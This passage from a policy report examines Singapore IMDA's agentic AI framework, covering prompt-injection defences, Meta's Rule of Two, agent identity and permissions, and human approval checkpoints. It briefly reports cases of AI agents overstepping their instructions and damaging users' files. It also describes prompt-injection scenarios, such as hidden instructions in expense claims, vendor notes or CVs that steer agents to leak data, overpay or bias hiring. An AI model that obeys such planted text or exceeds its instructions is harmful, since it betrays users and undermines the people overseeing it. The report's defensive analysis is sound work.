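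These results support IMDA's doubts about prompt-layer controls, but they do not show that rule-based controls always work. Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two system-level defences to their agent, whose only tool could run almost any command on a computer. *Progent* checks each action against a least-privilege policy. *CaMeL* derives its restrictions from the user's request, before untrusted material can influence them, and controls where data may go. The researchers reproduced only its core principle.

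| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence / CaMeL-style / Progent | Tasks completed: no defence / CaMeL-style / Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% / 31.5% / 35.0% | 48.5% / 41.5% / 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% / 31.9% / 30.5% | 23.6% / 25.0% / 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% / 43.0% / 43.0% | 54.0% / 31.5% / 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% / 55.2% / 63.5% | 71.5% / 64.5% / 25.5% |

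Neither defence clearly reduced attacks on any of these models, and Progent greatly reduced the number of completed tasks on three of them. This is probably because many attacks involved small changes to project files, which the agent also had to edit for its legitimate work. A rule that permits editing cannot easily separate a good edit from a bad one. The shop's payment tool only has to compare an amount with a limit, which is much simpler.

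Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. They also took attacks that had succeeded against this agent and replayed them on two commercial coding agents with more structured tools, where only 102 of 456 attempts succeeded. This is consistent with narrower tools helping, but the products differ in other ways, and some attacks might have failed on a second attempt even against the original agent.

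System-level defences have done much better on AgentDojo, where CaMeL prevented nearly all attacks while its agents remained useful. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks are too simple to show how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. An agent asked to pay a bill, for instance, can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money, so a defence can fix this plan at the start and block everything else. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

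Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in which the agent always has to adapt, and combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Each task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shopping site's request that the user log in before paying. They tested ten defences and found almost all either insecure or too restrictive. Marking untrusted text and repeating the request gave too little protection. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan blocked much legitimate work. Two filters treated helpful instructions as attacks, which left the agents almost useless. Progent also performed poorly, because it is hard to write accurate policies for a large set of tools.

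*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Changes to the text preserved usefulness but added almost no security, while checks on actions stopped explicit violations but also blocked legitimate requests. Some of these checks relied on additional models, which slowed the agent considerably.

The evidence favours rule-based controls most strongly where the deployer knows in advance what the agent has to do. A refund procedure has a predictable sequence and a clear limit, so a strict rule blocks little useful work. Investigating an unfamiliar software fault has neither, so a strict rule may block more. SOPs and narrow tools make good rules easier to write, which is a further reason for deployers to use them.

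Rules can also reduce the harm in cases that still require judgment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that a carefully designed system may remain secure even if its model is vulnerable. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) suggests replacing raw text that an attacker may control with narrow pieces of information and a limited set of choices. In the clinic, one model could read a patient's message and output only a date and one of three requests: book, move or cancel. A second model could act on this output without seeing the message. The first model might still choose the wrong date, but a hidden request for the patient list could not reach the second.

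### Meta's Rule of Two

IMDA's further resources include a simpler design rule, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Together, the three make prompt injection especially dangerous. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate its actions.

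The three properties in the rule correspond to the steps of a typical attack, in which an agent receives a hostile email, collects private messages and sends them to the attacker. Removing any one property blocks the attack, as Meta illustrates with three hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Untrustworthy input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or external communication |
|---|---|---|---|
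| Travel assistant | Yes, from the web | Yes | Restricted: a person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Yes | Restricted: it works in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private data | Yes |
| Internal coding agent | Restricted: it filters data by author | Yes | Yes |

The clinic's appointment agent has all three properties because it reads patients' messages, can access their records, and changes bookings. Under the rule, the clinic would have to restrict one of these properties or have staff approve the agent's actions. Bank of Singapore's agents read documents from clients and handle private financial data, but they only produce a draft for a person to check, so they appear to comply.

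A deployer can apply the rule at the design stage without estimating probabilities. The rule is also less restrictive than a ban on risky tools, because Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For instance, an agent could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Persistent memory complicates this approach, because a saved note can carry untrusted text into a new session.

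Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it covers every risk. The rule does not prevent hallucinations or ordinary mistakes, so the internal coding agent in the table could follow it fully and still delete the wrong database. A person may also approve a harmful action without reading it.

### The cost of tight limits

Each restriction on an agent blocks some useful actions along with the harmful ones. Under these principles, the safest agent would have no tools, but it could do little more than a chatbot. Suppose 90% of the shop's refunds are below $200 and 98% are below $500. With a $200 limit, staff would handle one refund in ten. A $500 limit would reduce this to one in fifty, but a wrong refund could then cost the shop up to $500 instead of $200.

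Limits on information can have drawbacks too. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in the United States and Singapore, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. The agents can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade would disrupt a marketing event. Strict least privilege would limit each agent to its own team's data and probably prevent such warnings.

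Stability chose tighter limits for Howard, its first agent for outsiders. Howard has its own memory, which the internal agents fill with information they select. Employees also check messages from outsiders before Howard receives them. These limits reduce the danger from strangers, but what goes into Howard's memory still depends on the internal agents' judgment, and the checks take staff time. Stability expects to drop the message checks as Howard becomes safer and more reliable.

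*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that privilege policies can provide firm guarantees but need careful specification. Such rules also need maintenance. If the clinic adds video consultations, it has to update the agent's tools and rules, or the agent will refuse valid requests. An organisation with hundreds of agents has to repeat this work many times. A general rule is easier to maintain, but it may be too loose for some agents and too strict for others.

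A deployer can measure part of the useful work a proposed limit would prevent by running the same tasks with and without it before launch. If the limit blocks many legitimate tasks, a narrower tool may restore most of them with less risk than broader access. For example, the clinic might find that its agent fails whenever a patient asks for a longer appointment. It could add a tool that extends a booking into free time, without giving the agent general permission to edit the calendar.

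## Agent identity and delegated permission

Limits on an agent work only if other systems can recognise the agent. Suppose the clinic's appointment agent logs in to the calendar with the account of Mei, a receptionist. The agent can then do anything Mei can do there, including exporting the patient list, which it never needs to do. If 40 appointments disappear one afternoon, the log will show Mei's name whether she cancelled them herself, she asked the agent to do it, or the agent followed a hostile message from a patient.

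Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) traces this problem to systems designed for human users, in which investigators cannot tell whether a person or that person's agent acted. A shared account also makes an incident harder to contain, because the clinic cannot lock out the agent without locking out Mei. IMDA therefore advises organisations to cover agents with the identity management they already use to trace what employees do.

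### Who is acting, and what it may do

*Authentication* establishes who is acting, and *authorisation* determines what that party may do. When the clinic's agent asks to move a booking, the software around the model sends the agent's credential with the request. The calendar checks that the credential belongs to the appointment agent. It then checks whether that agent may edit bookings, and records the request and the result.

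Version 1.5 recommends giving an agent an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. In a common design, the agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the calendar checks the signature with a matching public key. A program impersonating the appointment agent cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The clinic should keep that key out of any text the model reads, because a prompt injection could make the model reveal it.

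Neither check shows whether a request is sensible. If a prompt injection makes the agent request tomorrow's patient list, the request still carries a genuine credential. But the clinic can see afterwards which agent made the request and cancel that agent's credential without affecting anyone else.

### What IMDA recommends

Version 1.0 recommended giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to an accountable party and recording the capacity in which it acts, as Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reported. Version 1.5 adds detail on identity and authority.

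| Recommendation | Version | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity | Both | Create separate accounts for the appointment agent and the billing agent |
| Tie the identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department | Both | Make the front-desk manager answerable for the appointment agent |
| Record the capacity in which the agent acts | Both | Log scheduled reminders separately from bookings the agent moves for a patient |
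| Make the identity cryptographically verifiable | 1.5 | Have the calendar check a signature on every request |
| Issue and track all identities and permissions centrally | 1.5 | Keep one catalogue of agents and remove those no longer in use |
| Limit authority to a set time or session, and generally make it non-transferable | 1.5 | Issue a credential that expires and that no other agent may use |

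If the billing agent reports to a coordinating agent, the clinic still has to name a person or department responsible for the coordinating agent, because an agent cannot be held accountable for a mistake. A department remains when an employee leaves, but the clinic also needs to know whom to call when something goes wrong.

An agent may switch between acting alone and acting for a user, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The clinic therefore needs to record, for each action, whether the agent was acting alone or for a user. A useful log entry would name the agent, any person it acted for, the action and the permission it relied on.

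The central catalogue is IMDA's remedy for agent sprawl, in which an organisation loses track of its agents. The Singapore Law Watch opinion piece *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers* compares such a catalogue to staff records, since it lists each agent's name, owner, permissions and past actions. An employer usually notices when an employee leaves, but an agent can keep a working credential long after its project has ended. With a catalogue, the organisation can look for agents that have been idle for, say, three months and remove their access.

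A catalogue covers only registered agents. The clinic can make registration hard to avoid by issuing agent credentials only through the central system. An employee could still give an unregistered agent their own password, so the clinic also has to forbid this and look for signs of it.

Time limits reduce the damage from a stolen credential. If an agent needs access for ten minutes each night, a thief could use a permanent credential at any time, but could use one that expires after the job only during those ten minutes. Short limits work less well for longer tasks. A patient might ask the agent to watch for an earlier slot over the next three weeks. South and colleagues list lasting authority for such tasks as an open problem. One solution is a permission that lasts three weeks but covers only that patient's booking.

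IMDA also recommends explicit procedures for granting an agent extra permissions when it needs them. If a doctor falls ill, the front-desk manager could let the agent move that day's bookings, with the extra permission ending that evening.

### No more permission than the user has

As a rule of thumb, IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, if a clinic lets Mei see bookings but not medical notes, she should not be able to get around that restriction by authorising an agent to summarise the notes for her. IMDA also recommends keeping clear records of the permissions users delegate to agents.

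Read literally, this rule covers only the permissions a user sets. An agent may also have permissions that come with its role. Suppose the clinic builds one assistant for all its staff and gives it access to medical notes because the doctors need them. If the notes system checks only the assistant's permissions, Mei can ask for a patient's diagnosis and receive it, although she never changed a setting. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

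The clinic can prevent this by allowing an action only if both the agent and its current user have permission to take it.

| | Read bookings | Change bookings | Read medical notes | Issue invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant's own permissions** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Mei's permissions** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Assistant acting for Mei** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Doctor's permissions** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
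| **Assistant acting for the doctor** | Yes | No | Yes | No |

For this to work, the notes system has to identify the user, and it should do so from the login, not from the model. If the model fills in the user's name like any other input, Mei could write that she is the doctor, and the model might enter the doctor's name.

The overlap is also only an upper limit. A finance director who is allowed to pay any supplier could pass that whole power to an agent without breaking the rule, but least privilege would call for a much narrower permission. Speed matters too, because a receptionist with permission to open any booking might open a hundred in a day, while an agent with the same permission could copy thousands in minutes.

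### Where existing systems fall short

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not yet handle agents robustly. One weakness is that they usually define permissions in advance, as fixed *scopes*. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, works this way. To give a program access to a calendar, for example, a user logs in to the calendar and approves a list of scopes, such as reading and editing bookings. The calendar then issues a token, which the program presents with later requests in place of the user's password.

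IMDA cites the integration of OAuth 2.1 into MCP as an example of adapting an established standard to agents. With it, the clinic's agent could connect to the calendar's MCP server using a token that covers only bookings. This is much safer than a shared password, but a scope for editing bookings doesn't limit how many the agent can change. The same token that lets it move one booking at a patient's request, which is routine, would also let it move 40 at midnight, which would probably mean that something had gone wrong.

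According to IMDA, agents in more complex settings need finer permissions that can change with the context, the level of risk and the goal of the task. The clinic could add a separate check that considers the time, the number of changes and whose booking it is. It could instead ask a person to approve each unusual request, but people who face constant requests may stop reading them. South and colleagues list this consent fatigue among the open problems with fast agents.

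Identity systems also tend to assume that one person uses each login, which causes trouble when an agent serves several people. Suppose Mei and a doctor plan a patient's follow-up in a shared chat with the assistant. If the assistant has only the permissions they share, it can't read the notes the doctor needs. If it uses the doctor's permissions, its answer may show Mei information from the notes that she isn't allowed to see. Checking access at the database does not solve this, because the information can spread through the chat or the assistant's memory. Separate sessions are safer but lose much of the convenience of a shared assistant.

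Agents that create other agents are harder still to manage. If an agent creates three sub-agents, and each new sub-agent creates three more, there are 39 sub-agents after three rounds. Copying the original agent's credential to all of them would give each one the same access as the original, and nobody could tell from the log which agent took which action. It would also conflict with IMDA's advice that authority should generally not be transferable.

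The original agent could instead request a new credential for each sub-agent from the central system. Each credential would record the chain of delegation, for example from a patient to the appointment agent to a helper that searches for free slots. Each step could remove permissions but never add any, so the helper might be able to read the calendar but not change it. If the clinic cancels the appointment agent's access, all 39 sub-agents have to lose theirs too, which is difficult if some of them run on another company's systems.

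Deployers can already buy partial solutions for use within a single organisation. IMDA's examples are Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard, which extend existing identity systems to agents. A deployer that buys agents from a vendor can ask for a separate identity token and a log of tool calls for each one. If the vendor offers neither, IMDA suggests considering another product or limiting the agent's access to sensitive data.

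Standards that work between organisations are less settled. Williams (2026), prepared for a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, maps the competing proposals. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, some drafts build on the internet's naming system, but most of those on OAuth and agent tokens do not. Of 18 drafts at the ITU's standards arm, 16 rely on other methods, including shared ledgers, digital certificates and agent registries. A deployer that adopts one of these proposals now may have to replace it later.

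### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, the data privacy company whose payroll agent works under a payment ceiling, avoids many of these difficulties by writing the whole delegation into a credential for a single task. Each month the agent calculates gross and net pay and government-mandated contributions, validates expense claims and cross-references account details before the company pays its staff. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues what Terminal 3 calls a Verifiable Credential of Intent. It sets out:

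- the employee records the agent may access
- the contribution rates that apply
- the thresholds, eligible categories and daily caps for expense claims
- the ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a buffer.

Every action then passes through a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the hardware that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the computer. The hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that the credential does not permit. Employee ID numbers, salaries and bank details stay inside this environment. The agent sees only a meaningless reference code for each employee and a general reason when the system flags a case. A ledger designed to resist tampering records every step, including blocked ones.

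If an employee hid an instruction in an expense claim to pay $50,000 for "relocation", the model might accept it, but the hardware would reject any category or amount that the credential does not allow. If the hidden instruction were to reveal colleagues' salaries, the agent would have no salary data to reveal. Terminal 3 says the risk of such leaks is "eliminated by design". This claim is reasonable for data the agent never receives, as long as the hardware and its software work as intended. The flags could still reveal something about an employee to anyone who can match the reference code to a name.

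The credential limits payment errors but does not rule them out. Suppose base salaries total $1,000,000 and the director adds a 5% buffer, making the ceiling $1,050,000. If the correct payroll is $1,020,000, the agent could overpay by up to $30,000 without exceeding the ceiling. The expense caps reduce this risk, but a false claim for a permitted amount would still pass, as with the shop's refund limit. An outdated contribution rate in the credential would affect everyone.

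Fixed permissions suit payroll unusually well because the task changes little from month to month, one person grants the authority, and one agent uses it. Terminal 3 describes only the design and reports no error rates or results from attempted attacks, so the case is better evidence that such a credential is feasible than that it works under attack.

### The debate over a national registry

A catalogue or credential controlled by one organisation is of little help in identifying an unknown agent from outside it. If a patient's AI agent asks a clinic to move an appointment, the clinic has to find out whose agent it is and whether the patient authorised the change. On 4 November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, raised a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure for agents. She argued that agents now act on people's behalf and can no longer be treated as machines that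 humans operate, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). AsiaOne reports that she proposed a registry through which different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate.

Jasmin Lau, the senior minister of state who replied for the government, supported the proposal's aims but did not commit to a registry. She said confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. She said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a national registry "may eventually be needed", in AsiaOne's paraphrase. Lau also wanted to avoid "walled gardens", Tin's term for separate systems that do not work together, and cited work by Visa and Google on agents that shop and pay.

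Of the public projects Lau named, IMDA's is closest to Tin's idea because it concerns agents on different platforms. IMDA, GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google are exploring whether the Domain Name System (DNS) could identify and verify agents. DNS translates names, such as a clinic's web address, into the numeric addresses that computers use.

Two industry proposals illustrate how this could work. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* explains that DNS-AID lets agents publish information about themselves in DNS records, while the Agent Name Service lets owners base an agent's identity on a domain name they already have. The Linux Foundation (2026), which launched a project in May to develop DNS-AID, presents it as a way to find and verify agents without a central registry. Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox belong to that project and also work with IMDA. GoDaddy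 sells domain names, so it stands to gain if agents need them.

A DNS record could show the clinic that the assistant comes from a known company, but not that this patient allowed it to move this appointment. The clinic would need proof of that from the patient, such as a signed and limited token. Tin's registry would cover permissions as well as identities, but people may grant and withdraw permissions many times a day, and a central record would reveal a great deal about their lives. A registry that listed only agents and their owners would be easier to run and less intrusive, but the clinic would still need another way to check the patient's permission.

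The government has good reason to wait, because there are many competing standards and it might have to rebuild a registry based on the wrong one. But while it waits, large platforms may each develop their own way of verifying agents. A clinic may then have to support several methods or accept agents from only one platform, which both Tin and Lau want to avoid.

In finance, Lau cited Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is developing with financial institutions and AI firms. SAFR covers agents that perform tasks such as initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. Like Terminal 3's hardware, it adds a check between an agent's decision and its execution. It verifies the agent's identity and authority, can call for human review, and records the decision. MAS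 published a paper on the framework on 3 July 2026, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so banks do not have to follow it.

GovTech Singapore is building a registry to help government agencies track their AI agents and the officers responsible for them. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported in June that the registry would also track what the agents do. It is one of a set of tools that GovTech was testing with some officers before a wider release planned for later in 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. Agencies use both their own agents and vendors' products, so the registry will have to cover agents whose inner workings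 the government cannot see. By running it, the government should learn how hard it is to keep such a record complete before deciding whether the whole country needs one, though this registry will not help a clinic identify a stranger's assistant.

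## Human approval of consequential actions

Even if the clinic's agent has permission to edit bookings, a person should probably decide whether it cancels 40 appointments in one afternoon. IMDA wants people to keep meaningful control over such decisions, but acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. If the agent sends 300 texts a day and a receptionist spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes two and a half hours.

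IMDA addresses this dilemma with *checkpoints*, where the agent must wait for a person's approval. The agent does routine work alone, and people save their attention for the few actions that could do serious harm. This works only if the checkpoints are in the right places and the approvers recognise bad requests.

### Where to put the checkpoints

Both versions of the framework suggest checkpoints for four kinds of action:

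- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Atypical behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions beyond a user's own limit**, such as purchases above an amount the user has chosen.

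Read literally, this list would require a person to approve every text the clinic's agent sends. The clinic could instead approve the wording of its standard confirmation once, let ordinary software fill in the date and time, and refer only unusual messages to staff. The clinic also has to define normal behaviour in order to detect atypical behaviour. A rule that stops the agent after ten cancellations in an hour would catch the 40 cancellations. It would also stop the agent on a morning when a doctor is ill, but a person should probably look at the bookings then anyway.

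User-defined limits let a cautious person be stricter than the organisation, but they may not have that effect. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

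The group with rules blocked only 40% of the excess actions, while the group without them blocked 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. A rule that only asks for approval protects users only if they are willing to refuse. Yan recruited part of the group with rules later, without random assignment, and some participants may have wanted extras such as $12 travel insurance.

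### What an approval request should contain

IMDA advises deployers to keep approval requests short and in context, without long logs or raw data. Version 1.5 adds that a request should make the risk clear and include other useful information, such as a confidence score. For example, a receptionist can judge little from "Update 40 records in the appointments table?", while "Cancel all 40 of Thursday's appointments? There are no free slots for these patients this week" is almost as short and shows how patients would be affected.

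A request can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

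The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
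| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as in the full log, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, although they then took longer to decide. In the last design, a one-sentence summary explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers decided faster with this summary than with the full log and approved fewer unsafe requests, but each design had only 20 reviewers, so the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. The summary had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

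These results support version 1.5's advice to state the risk, but that requires working out the risk first. Hossain and colleagues did this with software that tracks which data each file came from, much as taint tracing does. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. An approver who relies on a summary based on its output could easily miss the other 13.

Clearer presentation can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how a web-browsing agent shows users the record of its work. In the final study, 12 participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said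 they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

### Approving, editing or justifying

IMDA considers a choice between approval and rejection sufficient for a simple action, such as opening a database, but suggests that a person may do better to edit a plan. Suppose a doctor is away on Thursday and the agent plans to move all 20 patients to the following week. The receptionist knows that one of them can't wait that long. Editing the plan lets her change that patient's appointment, whereas she would otherwise have to accept the bad change or reject the 19 good ones with it.

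Agent platforms already offer forms of human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that users of Amazon's Bedrock Agents can confirm a proposed action, or take back control to change its details or add information. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

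People seem readier to object to plans than to individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take individual actions. Part of the gap may exist because most individual commands are harmless, while a plan leaves more room for differences of taste, so the figures don't prove that people review plans more carefully.

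Whoever approves a plan also cannot foresee what the agent will read afterwards, which may include a prompt injection, so the deployer still needs checkpoints at consequential steps. Users may welcome these checkpoints. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end.

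For high-risk actions, version 1.5 suggests that deployers could require reviewers to write a justification before approving or rejecting a request. This makes it harder to approve requests without thinking, but a reviewer who has to write twenty justifications a day may start pasting the same sentence into each one.

### Checkpoints at Tencent and X0PA

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, applies different rules to different actions in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use.

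| Action | Default rule in CodeBuddy |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system | Approval, which is then permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch material from the web | Approval |
| Use external tools through MCP | Rules to allow, ask or deny, and a trust check when a new server first connects |

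Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. An internal documentation site might allow routine edits without approval, which reduces the number of requests where mistakes matter least. A project with access to passwords or live systems needs stricter settings.

The permanent approvals are harder to justify. Permission to run a shell command may outlast permission to edit files, even though a shell command can edit files and do much else. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. CodeBuddy partly compensates by looking for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

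CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, it tells the user that it will copy and compress the database, save the copy under today's date and leave the original unchanged. Even a short command can be hard to judge without an explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains.

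Tencent does not describe how it checks these explanations. If the agent's model writes them, an attacker who makes the agent run a harmful command might also make it describe the command as harmless. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the details of an action from a separate record of what the agent did. A deployer can at least show the exact command beside the explanation.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Its agents provide matching scores and reasons for their rankings, and recruiters can override them. X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise cases the agents may handle badly, such as candidates with unusual career paths or little available data.

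As with Bank of Singapore's memos, the agents can still shape a decision that a person formally makes. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this tendency, called *anchoring bias*, among the obstacles to oversight. A recruiter with 400 applications may also never open the lowest-ranked ones. X0PA's customers could test for this by having someone read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores.

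X0PA can use recruiters' feedback to refine the system, but if recruiters accept most rankings out of habit, that feedback will mostly confirm what the system already does. Neither case study reports how often reviewers caught a mistake.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

IMDA warns that approvers remain susceptible to *automation bias*, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. They can also develop *alert fatigue*, a loss of attention caused by too many requests. A receptionist with automation bias might read a request properly and still approve it because the agent is usually right, while one with alert fatigue might approve it without reading it. Version 1.5 adds that human-like design can influence approvers.

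Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate could mean that users are careless or that the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

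The decline during long sessions is consistent with alert fatigue, but the low rate at the start suggests that fatigue isn't the only cause. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting a live service. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative design. One likely reason is that half of their requests were unsafe, which may have kept them alert. Unsafe requests are rare in ordinary work, so approvers come to expect that the next one will be fine. Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to prevent this. Yan's participants with rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet approved more of the excess actions they saw.

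Similar problems appear outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. Some users had turned approvals off to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic research on Claude Code, reports that full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can be sensible for a long coding task, but nobody can interrupt a payment that takes a second, so IMDA's checkpoints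 for irreversible actions are still useful with experienced users.

Approval is even harder when an attacker has taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents, including one whose hiring advice was biased by a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and in some scenarios experts were more susceptible than other participants. Version 1.5 advises deployers to ensure that overseers have the expertise to judge an agent's actions. Overseers do need expertise to review work such as code, but the study suggests that it may also lead them to trust a process that looks familiar. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

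Attackers can also target the approval process. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

IMDA recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval, and Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this. But in an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that replacing careful manual review with the check could make users less safe, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

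### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

Both versions recommend regular audits of human oversight, but only version 1.5 proposes indicators. One is the *override rate*, the share of an agent's actions that people reject or modify. IMDA notes that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping.

The override rate, which is the share of requests that reviewers refuse, does not show on its own how many bad requests they catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and reviewers should refuse 20 of them. If they refuse five, the override rate is 0.5%, and they have caught at most a quarter of the bad requests, or fewer if any of those refusals were mistaken. But if a better agent made only five bad requests in 1,000, the same rate could mean that reviewers caught all of them. Someone who refused 20 of the first agent's requests at random would have the ideal rate of 2%, but would on average catch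 fewer than one of the 20 bad requests.

The deployer can tell these cases apart by adding requests whose right answer it knows, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The clinic might occasionally ask a receptionist to approve the cancellation of a whole week's appointments, with the software set to cancel nothing even if she approves. IMDA does not list such test requests among its indicators, though they fit its advice to audit oversight.

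If the receptionist refuses 18 out of 20 test requests, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 70% to 97%, so the clinic needs more tests before it can compare her with a colleague. It should also check how often she approves legitimate requests, because someone who refuses every request would catch all the bad ones. The tests should be rare and realistic. If they always involve patients who don't exist, staff may learn to recognise the tests without getting better at recognising mistakes.

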